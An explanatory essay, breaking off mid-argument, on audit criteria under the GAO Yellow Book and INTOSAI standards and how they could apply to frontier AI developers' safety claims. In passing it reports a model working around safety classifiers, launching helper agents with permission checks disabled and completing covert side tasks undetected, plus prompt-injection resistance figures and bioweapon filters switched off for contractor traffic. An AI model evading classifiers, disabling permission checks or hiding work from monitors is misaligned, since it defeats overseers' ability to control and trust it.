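# Performance audit criteria, compliance tests and AI safety claims

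## Audits, criteria and AI safety claims

In an audit, someone independent of an organisation compares what it did with what it should have done, and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves. Most people know audits from company accounts, but governments also audit things other than money, such as whether a benefits office pays the right people or a transport agency inspects its bridges. Researchers have recently proposed similar scrutiny for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These companies publish long statements about how safe their systems are, and outsiders mostly have to take these statements on trust.

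### The parties to an audit, and what makes a finding

An audit involves three parties: the auditor, the audited body and the user of the report. The audited body is the department, charity or company whose work the auditor examines. The audit is done for the user, who may be a legislature, an investor, a regulator or anyone else who relies on the result. A legislator, for example, needs an auditor because she can't go into the licensing office and read the files herself. She therefore needs the auditor to be independent of the office, and she needs to see how the auditor got from the files to the conclusion.

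Suppose an auditor visits that licensing office and calculates that applications took 41 days on average last year. The legislator can't judge the office from that figure alone, since 41 days might be a disgrace or a great improvement. But if a rule requires the office to decide applications within 30 days, the auditor has a finding that the office is too slow. Auditors call the 30-day rule the *criterion*, which states what ought to be the case, and the 41 days the *condition*, which is what they found.

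The office can dispute the count by asking whether the auditor included the weeks spent waiting for applicants to send missing papers. It can also dispute the rule by asking whether 30 days was a requirement or an aspiration, and whether it covered this type of licence. More counting can settle the first dispute but not the second. The criterion also determines what the auditor should have measured. If the rule covers every application, the average is the wrong statistic, and the auditor has to go back and count the late ones.

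### GAO and the Yellow Book

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, maintains the country's government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book. *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) describes their purpose as helping audit organisations do reliable, objective work that others can use to hold officials to account for public resources. The revision mainly changes how audit organisations manage the quality of their own work. It has applied to new performance audits (roughly, audits of how well a program works) since 15 December 2025. GAO revises the standards using public comments and advice from an outside council.

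Auditors of federal, state and local government programs use the book, as GAO notes. Federal law requires it for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, and for audits of states, cities and non-profit bodies that spend large amounts of federal grant money. It does not bind private AI companies, or auditors they might hire, unless a law or contract requires it. It is relevant to AI because it explains in detail, after half a century of refinement, what an auditor needs before telling the public that something fell short.

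AI auditing is less mature, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. The paper uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available, from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information verify these developers' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against each company's own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices.

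All three parties are recognisable in this proposal. The developer is the audited body, and the users are the policymakers, investors, insurers and customers who are affected by the results but can't inspect the systems. The auditor's position is weak. Most outside assessments today rest on public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give assessors access to more than that, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and whether the result is published.

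The second job in the proposal plainly calls for criteria. The first, finding out whether claims are true, needs them only for some claims. For example, an auditor can't verify a claim that a risk is "low" until somebody defines "low".

### Where developers make their claims

Developers make safety claims mainly in three kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies a new model and reports the tests the developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. A *safety framework* is a standing company policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when they appear. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A *risk report* makes a broader argument about how dangerous the company's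 models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February sets out part of that argument as numbered claims.

The framework sets the thresholds, the system card gives test results against them, and each new card updates the overall assessment in the latest risk report. Companies also make claims in less formal places, such as launch announcements and company posts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models.

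An auditor would notice that the developer produced most of the evidence. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with outside testers contributing some. Published claims can also change. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected health benchmark scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured test. Another expanded the stated limits of the alignment tests (tests of whether the model acts as its developer intends), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These changes are improvements, but an audit report would have to specify which version of a claim the auditor had examined.

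### Four kinds of safety claim

The claims in these documents fall roughly into four kinds: what a model can do, how it tends to behave, how well a safeguard works, and what the company did.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. It meant that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Claims about what a model can do are fairly easy to audit because the auditor can ask for a demonstration, or for several when, as here, the claim covers many systems.

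It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may have found a real limit or may not have tried the right approach. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons.

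In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards, looked at the same judgment for the next model, Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it. Teams of participants had used the model on demanding research tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Without a stated threshold, readers cannot tell whether 25 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, just as they could not judge the licensing office's 41 days without the 30-day rule.

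OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) addresses a small part of this problem. It separates the evaluations used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which tests were meant to count.

**How a model tends to behave.** A model may be able to do something but rarely do it. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges) and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic reported that such cases "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model).

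That figure is exact, but it counts only what the monitoring caught. In the same card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An auditor would also want to know the total number of completions, because a rate below one in ten thousand could still mean nearly a hundred cases in every million.

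OpenAI based its claim about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on a comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. Improvement over the previous model is a criterion an auditor could check, but meeting it does not establish that either model's rate is acceptable.

**How well a safeguard works.** *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse". An auditor can do little with "strong" until someone specifies against whom and for how long. OpenAI made a more specific claim when it reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from an earlier 96.23%. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads. The share that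 succeeded fell from nearly 4 in 100 to about 1 in 500. This result applies to the attacks OpenAI tried, and real attackers will invent others.

It also matters exactly which system the tester had. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the outer layer of biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A tester could therefore truthfully have written "rarely refuses" or "always refuses" about GPT-6.2 Astra within the same three weeks, and an auditor who left out the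 configuration would have misled readers.

OpenAI wrote that, before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra, it had "instituted new blocking alignment evaluations", meaning tests that can hold a model back from internal use. It also said that it had paused any work on the model that did not comply with its new safeguards until the work complied. These are factual claims, and if they are true there should be dated test results, approvals and logs.

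Company records can also contain facts that no test of a model would reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop the company's models from helping build biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The condition is very clear, but an auditor could call it a breach only if a rule required the classifiers to cover contractor traffic.

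Claims about company conduct look the easiest of the four to check. They usually have a yes-or-no answer, and they concern past events that leave records, which an auditor can rely on if the company keeps them honestly and grants access to them. Claims about demonstrated capabilities probably come next, along with claims about safeguards tested in a stated configuration against stated attacks. Claims that a model cannot do something, or will hardly ever do it, are the hardest to check because they cover many situations that nobody has tried.

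The claims that matter most to the public often combine all four kinds. As Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic in August raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Such a rating draws on what the models can do, how they behave, whether the safeguards hold and whether staff follow procedure.

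METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, has reviewed a claim of this sort from Anthropic's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material for the review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This finding concerns the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. METR published two versions of the review in May 2026 because it expected Anthropic to amend the section.

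In the licensing office, somebody had written down "30 days" before the auditor arrived. For AI safety claims, it is often unclear whether anybody has written down an equivalent criterion, or who would have the standing to do so. It is then also unclear what an auditor would judge a claim against, whether the claim is about a model's skill at hacking, its behaviour outside the tests, the strength of a filter, or the conduct of the company that built the model.

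## How the Yellow Book defines a performance audit

The Yellow Book dates from 1972, and its definition of a performance audit has changed several times since. Most of the changes concern the criterion. The 1994 definition leaves it out, the 2003, 2007 and 2011 definitions include it, and the current one leaves it out again. However, since 2018 the fieldwork rules have explained more fully what makes a criterion suitable.

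### The definition since 1994

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (1994) defined a performance audit as "an objective and systematic examination of evidence" that ends in an independent assessment of how a government body or program performs. There were two types. In an economy and efficiency audit, auditors examined whether a body used its staff, property and other resources well. In a program audit, they examined whether a program achieved what the legislature wanted. The definition implicitly required criteria for both, because an auditor can't call an office overstaffed without some idea of how many staff it should have.

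By 2003 the definition said that auditors assess a program's performance and management "against objective criteria", wording reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Performance Audits*. The definition also grew to include forward-looking studies. GAO had proposed this in a 2002 draft, after its advisory council noted that the existing standards for performance audits suited forward-looking work too. The preface to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2003) lists the wider definition among the main changes.

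The 2007 revision tied the definition more tightly to evidence. Paragraph 1.25, in GAO's *Chapter 1*, defines performance audits as engagements that provide "assurance or conclusions" from an evaluation of "sufficient, appropriate evidence against stated criteria". Its examples of criteria are specific requirements, measures and defined business practices. Under paragraph 1.26, the auditor gives reasonable assurance that the evidence is good enough to support the conclusions. This is not assurance that the program works, since the auditor may conclude that it is a failure.

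Auditors could write "stated criteria" themselves, without anyone else having stated them beforehand. The fieldwork rules of the same revision, in GAO's *Chapter 7*, allowed them to use a program's stated purpose and goals as criteria or to develop additional ones. The criteria had to be relevant to the audit's objectives and permit consistent assessment.

Paragraph 2.10 of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2011) replaced "assurance or conclusions" with "findings or conclusions", shortened "stated criteria" to "criteria", and dropped the examples of criteria. The first change emphasizes the auditor's results, which readers can inspect and dispute one by one, rather than the auditor's confidence. It probably did not weaken the requirements, because the 2011 fieldwork chapter still had a section on reasonable assurance. Dropping "stated" seems to have changed little in practice, since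 auditors could already develop criteria themselves.

The larger change came in the July 2018 revision, which added a discussion of what makes a criterion suitable. GAO had received 95 letters with more than 1,700 comments on a draft. AGA's *Update on the Developments in Government Auditing Standards* (2018), training slides from a professional association for government accountants, lists criteria for performance audits among the key changes. The 2024 revision keeps the discussion under the same paragraph numbers.

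The current definition, in paragraph 1.21 of the 2024 revision of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, is that performance audits provide "objective analysis, findings, and conclusions" to help managers and overseers improve programs, cut costs, decide on corrective action and account to the public. It mentions neither evidence nor criteria, but both remain in the fieldwork rules, under which auditors are to "identify and use suitable criteria based on the audit objectives" (paragraph 8.07) and obtain sufficient, appropriate evidence (paragraph 8.90).

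Work without criteria did not fit the definition of a performance audit in the 2007 and 2011 wording. Under the current wording, only the fieldwork rules require a criterion, and it must be suitable. The description also allows an audit that only reports the current state of a program, and such an audit may need no criterion.

The Yellow Book gives auditors slightly more flexibility over criteria than over evidence. Paragraph 8.07, on criteria, uses "should", while paragraph 8.90, on evidence, uses "must". Both words have fixed meanings in the Yellow Book, and GAO explained in 2011 that auditors have to follow a "must" requirement whenever it is relevant. They have to follow a "should" requirement too, but in rare circumstances they may depart from it if they achieve its purpose by other means and record their reasons.

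Assurance has also become less prominent. The 2007 fieldwork chapter was organised around reasonable assurance, significance and audit risk. In the 2024 edition, evidence replaces reasonable assurance and is what an auditor now has to defend, though the word "assurance" still appears in several places.

Paragraph 8.14, also added in 2018, clarifies that the auditors themselves measure or evaluate the subject of a performance audit. They therefore do not need management to make a formal assertion first. An auditor can examine whether the licensing office is prompt even if its head has never claimed that it is. In an attestation engagement, by contrast, the auditor reports on subject matter, or a claim about it, for which somebody else is responsible.

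### Four categories of objective

An audit objective is a question about a program that the auditor tries to answer by assessing evidence against criteria. "Program" here includes policies, projects, processes and whole organisations. The objective determines which criteria are relevant and how much evidence the auditor needs. Auditors can usually refine the objective as they learn more, but they may not be free to if a statute or a legislature has set it.

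GAO sorts the objectives of performance audits into four main categories, which have been stable since 2007. An audit can combine several of them.

The first category is *program effectiveness and results*, together with economy and efficiency. The auditor asks how far a program achieves its goals, or what it costs to achieve them. In 2007, GAO used a job training program to illustrate the difference between outputs and outcomes. The number of people who complete the training is an output, while the percentage who find a job and still have one after a set period is an outcome. An auditor who counts only outputs might praise a program even if there are no jobs for the people it trains. Outcomes are harder to attribute to the program, because trainees might have found work without it, for example if a local factory opened that year.

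*Internal control* means the plans, methods, policies and procedures an organisation uses to try to make sure it meets its objectives. In the licensing office, a weekly list of applications that have passed day 20 would be a control. An auditor with an internal control objective asks whether such a list exists, whether staff act on it, and whether it would flag a delayed application before the deadline. The office could have poor controls and still have met every deadline last year because few people applied.

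*Compliance* objectives concern requirements, such as the 30-day limit, that come from laws, regulations, contracts, grant agreements and similar sources. The auditor takes the criterion from a rule that already binds the audited body. A performance audit can include a compliance objective alongside the others. The requirements can cover matters other than money, such as who receives a service, how quickly they receive it, or how staff deliver it.

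In a *prospective analysis*, the auditor draws conclusions about the future from stated assumptions. For example, a legislature considering cutting the limit to 20 days might ask how many applications the office would then decide late. The office has no files from applications handled under the new limit, so the auditor has to examine the assumptions about how many people will apply, whether the office will hire more staff, and whether applicants will behave differently. Auditors may also assess forecasts that management has prepared.

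The four questions could have different answers for the same office. An office could comply with the 30-day limit while licensing unsafe kitchens, or miss the limit because its inspections are unusually thorough. A reader who sees only "the auditors found no problems" needs to know which question the auditors asked.

### The four elements of a finding

Under paragraph 8.116 of the 2024 revision, auditors develop the criterion, condition, cause and effect of a finding as far as the audit objectives require. The cause is what makes the condition differ from the criterion, and the effect is the consequence of that difference.

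Adding numbers to the invented example of the licensing office shows how the elements fit together. Suppose the office licenses food businesses, and a state regulation requires it to decide every application within 30 days of receiving all the papers. That requirement is the criterion. The office received 2,400 complete applications last year, and the auditor draws a random sample of 200 files.

The condition is that the 200 sampled applications took 41 days on average and 124 of them, or 62%, were late. The late ones took 53 days on average, while the other 76 took about 21. Because the sample is random, the auditor can estimate that about 1,490 of the year's 2,400 applications were late. The 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, which puts the true share between 55% and 69%.

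To find the cause, the auditor traces the late files and finds that every approval needs the signature of one deputy director, and that nobody can sign for her when she is away. The wait for her signature could explain the delays, but so could slow inspections or a surge in applications. The auditor therefore subtracts the days each late file spent waiting for the signature. Without that wait, 80 of the 124 late files would have met the limit, so the auditor can report it as the main cause. The other 44 files, 22% of the sample, would still have been late.

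GAO has this kind of reasoning in mind when it suggests that auditors assess whether their evidence gives a convincing argument for why the stated cause is the key factor. GAO also discusses a similar case, in which an auditor finds that a body has broken a law and then discovers that a badly designed control caused the violation. The non-compliance is the finding, and the faulty control is its cause. In the licensing office, the signature requirement was presumably meant to prevent mistakes and was designed without considering holidays.

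Late applicants waited an average of 23 days beyond the limit. Across about 1,490 late applications, the effect was some 34,000 days of excess waiting in a year. The auditor can't calculate lost income by multiplying this by a café's daily takings, because the office would have refused some of the applicants and others weren't ready to open. The auditor could estimate the loss from interviews or sales records. Without them, the auditor can still report lost income as a potential effect, as long as they make clear that nobody has measured it.

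The recommendation follows mostly from the cause. An auditor who had identified only the condition might have told the office to hire more case officers, who would have sent files faster to a desk where others were already waiting for a signature. An auditor who knew about the signature delay would recommend a second signatory and look separately at the 44 files that this would not have helped.

GAO lists poorly designed criteria among the common causes of a gap between what is and what ought to be. For example, if another law required the office to publish every application for 28 days of public objections, staff would have two days left for everything else, and the auditor might reasonably address the recommendation to the legislature. A gap can also be favourable. If an office decided every case in 12 days, a legislator might want to know how.

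Not every finding needs all four elements. A finding is complete when it addresses the audit's objectives and the report clearly relates those objectives to the elements. If the legislator asked only whether the office meets the limit, the auditor can stop after the criterion and the condition.

### What makes a criterion suitable

Under paragraph 8.17 of the 2024 revision, suitable criteria are relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and using them does not leave out significant information. The paragraph does not define these characteristics individually, so auditors have to apply the words in their ordinary sense, in light of the audit's objectives.

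A *relevant* criterion helps answer the audit's question. The 30-day limit helps an auditor judge whether the office is prompt, but not whether it licenses only safe kitchens.

A *reliable* criterion gives consistent results when different people apply it to the same facts. The 2007 fieldwork chapter similarly required criteria to permit consistent assessment. Two auditors who look at the same file will agree on whether the office decided it within 30 days. If the regulation had called for a decision "within a reasonable time", one might accept 41 days and the other might not.

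An *objective* criterion does not favour a particular answer. Suppose the head of the office learned in December that the average was 41 days and then announced a target of 45. That target is relevant and easy to apply, but the head of the office chose it to produce a good result.

Readers must also be able to *understand* the criterion. A legislator can follow a limit in days more easily than a weighted index of case complexity and staff availability, even if specialists preferred the index. She might not notice if the index set too low a standard for the office.

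The last characteristic is that the criterion should not lead the auditor to *omit significant information*. For example, an office can meet a 30-day limit by refusing every difficult application on day 29, and an auditor who measures only speed will miss this. If the legislator wants to know whether the office does its job well, the auditor needs a second criterion, perhaps the share of refusals that applicants overturn on appeal.

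These characteristics can conflict. The complexity index might omit less than the 30-day limit does but be harder to understand. GAO leaves auditors to weigh the characteristics using their professional judgment.

### Eight places to find one

Paragraph 8.18 gives eight examples of criteria. For the licensing office, they might look like this:

- laws and regulations that apply to the audited body, such as the 30-day limit
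- goals, policies and procedures that its own officials have set, such as an internal target of 25 days
- technically developed standards or norms, such as an engineering standard for kitchen ventilation
- expert opinions, for example the view of experienced licensing officials that a careful review takes up to 45 days
- performance in earlier periods, say an average of 55 days the year before
- defined business practices, such as a usual way of logging and tracking applications
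- contracts or grant agreements, if another agency pays the office to work to a schedule
- benchmarks, including how other bodies perform, such as an average of 33 days in the neighbouring state

Using the invented numbers in this list, the auditor could truthfully describe the average of 41 days in four ways. It is 14 days better than the previous year and within the experts' 45 days, but it is eight days worse than the neighbouring state and 16 days over the internal target. An office that could choose its own criterion would probably ask the auditor to compare the average with the previous year's. OpenAI did something similar when it compared GPT-6 Astra's behaviour with its predecessor's.

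GAO does not rank the eight examples, so a law does not automatically take precedence over an expert's opinion. The auditor has to choose criteria that fit the audit's objective. If the objective is to assess compliance, the 30-day limit is the obvious criterion, and a report that mentioned only the improvement since last year would omit significant information. If the objective is to determine whether the office is becoming more efficient, the comparison with last year is the natural place to start, although it can't show whether performance in either year was good enough.

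Expert opinion can also serve as a criterion, so an auditor can sometimes proceed without a written rule by asking people who know the field what good performance would look like. But the opinion still has to be suitable. If five experienced officials give answers ranging from 20 to 60 days, a result of 41 days would pass or fail depending on which official the auditor asked.

Auditors presume that criteria are suitable when laws, regulations or policies prescribe them for an engagement, unless something indicates otherwise. If the legislature orders an audit of the office against the 30-day limit, the auditor does not have to show that 30 days is better than 35, because that was the legislature's decision to make. The presumption can fail, for instance, if a second regulation gives a different limit for the same licence, or if the limit runs from the date of a form that no longer exists.

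The presumption covers only criteria that a law or policy prescribes *for the engagement*. The list of possible sources is broader and includes laws and policies that apply to the audited body. The internal target of 25 days is a manager's instruction to staff and prescribes nothing for the auditor. On this reading, the auditor could still use the target but would first have to check it against the five characteristics. GAO does not specify whose policies can trigger the presumption, so an organisation might argue that its own policies do. That would be odd, since the audited body could then write a lenient policy and benefit from the presumption.

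### Evidence that would persuade a knowledgeable person

Once the auditor has a criterion, the rest of the audit depends on evidence. GAO calls the quantity of evidence *sufficiency* and its quality *appropriateness*, which consists of relevance, validity and reliability. Relevance and reliability are also used to describe criteria, but here they describe the evidence.

Evidence is *relevant* if it is logically related to the issue and important to it. Files from two years ago have little relevance to whether the office met the limit last year.

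Evidence is *valid* to the extent that it provides a "meaningful or reasonable basis" for measuring what is being audited. It has to represent what it is claimed to represent. Suppose the office's database counts waiting time from the day a clerk opens an application, but the envelopes usually sit in a tray for nine days first. The database will understate how long applicants wait, even if every date in it is accurate.

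This part of the standard has improved. In 2007 GAO defined validity as the extent to which evidence rests on "sound reasoning or accurate information". The office could have defended its database under that wording, because the information in it was accurate. GAO announced in 2011 that it had clarified the definition, and the current version directly addresses accurate measurements of the wrong thing. The same problem arises in AI testing, where a score can be correct without measuring what the developer claims.

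*Reliability* is the consistency of results when someone measures or tests the information, and includes whether others can verify it. The database is partly reliable, since anyone who runs the same query will get the same average. But that average is wrong by nine days every time, so its consistency alone is not a good reason to trust it.

More evidence does not make up for a weakness in any of the three parts. The database covers all 2,400 applications, and the auditor's sample covers only 200. But if the auditor measured each wait in the sample from the postmark on the original envelope, the sample is better evidence of how long people waited.

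An auditor has enough evidence if it would "persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable". How much that takes depends on the finding. One well-documented late file is enough to show that the office broke the limit at least once, but not that most applications were late. A random sample of ten with six late files isn't enough to show that either, because it is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The sample of 200 puts the share at 55% or above, so a knowledgeable person could reasonably accept that most applications were late. GAO also presumes that higher audit risk calls for more and better evidence, and that stronger evidence may allow the auditor to use less of it.

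The test requires less than proof, since a knowledgeable person may find a conclusion reasonable and still think it could be wrong. But it requires more than the agreement of a casual reader, who might not think to ask when the timing starts.

GAO generally prefers what auditors observe or calculate themselves to what they learn indirectly, and original documents to copies. Testimony is generally better from people who can speak freely, have direct knowledge and are not biased. Evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party is usually more reliable than evidence from the audited body's managers. GAO warns that these comparisons do not settle the matter alone. For example, a candid manager may know more about the work being audited than an outsider does.

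Auditors often have to use information from the audited body anyway. They should find out what its officials, or other auditors, did to make sure the information was reliable. For the database, this might mean asking who enters the dates and whether anyone checks them. They may also test the information directly, for instance by comparing 50 database entries with the paper files. Auditors of AI developers would have to do a lot of this, because the developers produce most of the evidence about their own models.

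Suppose instead that the office has thrown away its envelopes and nobody can establish when applications arrived. The auditor should not use the database dates to support a finding about total waiting time. The auditor could look for corroboration, perhaps in applicants' postal receipts, or narrow the question to how long the office takes after opening an application. The auditor may also be able to report the result with its limitations. The missing evidence can itself be a finding, because the office can't know whether it is meeting its deadline without arrival dates.

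### Significance, audit risk and judgment

Two concepts guide where auditors put their effort. The first, *significance*, is the relative importance of a matter in its context. It corresponds to materiality in financial statement audits and has both quantitative and qualitative aspects. Forty licences that arrive a day late may matter less than one that arrives four months late and keeps a hospital kitchen closed. Auditors consider the matter's size, its nature, its effect on the program, and what an objective third party who knew the relevant facts would care about.

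*Audit risk* is the possibility that the auditor's findings, conclusions, recommendations or assurance are improper or incomplete. Weak evidence, a poor audit process or deliberate deception by the people under audit can cause this. Audit risk is different from the danger that the program itself poses. A very dangerous nuclear plant can present little audit risk if its records are complete and the auditor can inspect everything.

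Auditors must plan their work to reduce audit risk to "an acceptably low level", which the Yellow Book does not express as a percentage. The risk depends on factors such as the complexity of the work, the size of the program, how well the audited body detects its own errors, and the auditors' access to records. Auditors can lower it by examining more material, adding specialists or reviewers, finding better evidence, or narrowing their conclusions. For example, if the audited body lets auditors see only the files at its headquarters, they can limit their conclusion to headquarters and tell readers about the restriction.

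GAO explicitly relies on the auditor's professional judgment to decide how much weight to give each characteristic of a criterion, how significant a matter is, what kinds of evidence to use and how much evidence is enough. The 2024 revision gives no formula for any of these decisions, and it would be hard to write one that worked for both a food licensing office and a space program.

The main check on this judgment is that other people can examine it. Auditors must document their work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their conclusions. GAO describes what such an auditor should know, including audit processes, the applicable law and the subject matter, but it gives no similar description of the "knowledgeable person" in its paragraphs on evidence. This gap is small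 in a settled field such as licensing, where knowledgeable people will mostly agree on what a late application is. But where experts disagree about what counts as good evidence, an auditor may persuade one knowledgeable person but not another.

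## What a compliance test presupposes

A compliance test checks whether a condition meets a requirement already set in a law, contract, policy or standard. Under the Yellow Book, compliance is one of the objectives a performance audit may have, so auditors can check whether rules were followed and judge results in the same audit, although people often treat these as alternatives.

According to GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* (GAGAS is the formal abbreviation for the Yellow Book's standards), compliance can also be the subject of an attestation engagement, and auditors of financial statements report on compliance with rules that materially affect those statements. In the American system, then, "compliance" describes a question that auditors can ask in several types of audit.

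### Where the criterion comes from

INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, divides the work differently, into financial, performance and compliance auditing. Its *ISSAI 100 Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2025) sets principles for every public-sector audit, and separate standards develop them for each type. Under *ISSAI 300 Performance Audit Principles* (2019), a performance audit examines whether government activities are economical, efficient and effective. Roughly, this means paying a good price, getting the most out of the purchase, and achieving the intended result. Under *ISSAI 400 Compliance Audit Principles* (2019), a compliance audit assesses whether an activity complies with the "authorities" that govern the audited body, mainly laws, regulations and agreements, though they can include codes and general principles of good public management.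 ISSAI 3000 adds detailed requirements for performance audits, and ISSAI 4000 does so for compliance audits.

The separation isn't complete, because INTOSAI allows combined audits, in which the auditor decides whether performance or compliance is the main focus. A broken rule may then help to explain a poor result. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) uses the example of a ministry that buys official vehicles. A performance auditor might check that staff followed the purchasing procedures, but would also ask how often the vehicles stand unused, whether private firms pay less, and whether hiring would be cheaper. According to the handbook, the audit could become a "box-ticking" exercise without those questions.

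Pollitt, Girre and colleagues (1999), in *Performance or Compliance?*, studied the growth of performance audit in France, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Performance audit was still fairly new, and auditors claimed it took them beyond compliance and let them investigate directly whether public programs worked. The book argues that audit offices faced strategic choices and that the five countries followed somewhat different paths. *Central audit institutions and performance auditing*, a comparison of OECD countries, calls performance auditing a misnomer for what is mainly evaluation. That seems right about some of the work. An auditor who asks whether a job training program gets people into jobs is doing much the same thing as a social scientist, while an auditor who counts late licences is checking files against a rule.

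The origin of the criterion affects what an auditor has to defend. INTOSAI notes that performance auditors usually can't rely on legislation for an unequivocal criterion. They have to choose one, discuss it with the audited body and take responsibility for the choice. A compliance auditor doesn't have to defend the criterion, because someone else has set it, but does need it to be one that an auditor can use.

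### Four conditions for a settled standard

A requirement is much easier to test against if it is a *settled standard*. A settled standard has authority, a definite meaning, and an agreed method of measurement, and it does not change during the period under audit. These conditions come from asking how a compliance test can break down, not from GAO or INTOSAI.

A requirement has *authority* if someone with the power to bind the audited body has imposed it. The licensing office breaks no rule by being slower than its counterpart in the neighbouring state. A rule can also lack authority because it conflicts with a higher one. Suppose the legislature sets a limit of 30 days and a government department then issues a circular that allows 45. INTOSAI's *GUID 4900 Guidance on Authorities and Criteria* (2020) advises auditors to apply the law in such a case, and notes that the inconsistency can itself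 be a finding. An organisation's internal rules count as formal criteria only if they are part of the jurisdiction's formal rules.

Even a binding limit of 30 days may be unclear if the law does not specify calendar days or working days. Thirty working days take six weeks, or 42 calendar days. If the office decides an application after 41 calendar days, the decision is 11 days late if the limit is in calendar days and a day early if it is in working days. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 4000 Compliance Audit Standard* (2019) suggests that auditors consider what the lawmakers intended, ask the body responsible for the law, or look at earlier court decisions. Sometimes this won't help, for instance because the law leaves the details to an agency that hasn't written them yet. INTOSAI then advises auditors either to state in the report what they believe the law requires or to tell readers that the gap limited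 the audit.

People can agree on what a requirement means and still have no *agreed method of measurement*. Suppose a regulation limits the bacteria on kitchen surfaces to a certain number per square centimetre. One inspector swabs the chopping boards at the end of lunch and another swabs the shelves before opening, so the same kitchen fails the first inspection and passes the second. INTOSAI expects auditors to *operationalise* a criterion, that is, to work out exactly how to measure it. But if two competent inspectors operationalise the limit differently, and nobody has the authority to choose between their methods, the kitchen's owner can fairly object that the result depended on which inspector came.

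*Stability* allows a rule to change, provided the auditor can establish which version applied on a given date and the audited body can't rewrite the requirement after seeing its own results. If the limit drops from 45 days to 30 on 1 July, the auditor can apply each limit to the applications it covered. Some duties stay fixed while their content changes. INTOSAI gives the example of environmental work, where officials must always follow best practice but new knowledge and technology change what best practice is. An auditor can test such a duty only after establishing what best practice was at the time.

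Whether a standard is settled and whether it is a suitable criterion are separate questions. ISSAI 4000 lists nine characteristics of suitable criteria, which overlap with GAO's five. A *comparable* criterion, for example, is consistent with those that auditors used for similar bodies and in earlier audits of the same body. An *acceptable* one has the general agreement of independent experts, audited bodies, the legislature, the media and the public, which is hard to get in any field where experts disagree. The neighbouring state's average might do well on these characteristics and be a good criterion for a performance audit, though it binds nobody. A law that required the office to decide every application on a Tuesday would serve no sensible purpose, though it would be settled and very easy to test.

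### The argument from settled standards

The four conditions lead to an argument about AI:

1. A compliance test compares what the auditor finds with a requirement that somebody else has already fixed.
2. The comparison gives a definite answer only if the requirement is a settled standard.
3. No settled standard specifies how safe a frontier AI system has to be.
4. Therefore, no compliance test can currently establish that a frontier AI system is safe.

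Premise 1 is just the definition of a compliance test. Premise 2 generalises from the ways a test fails when authority, meaning, measurement or stability is missing.

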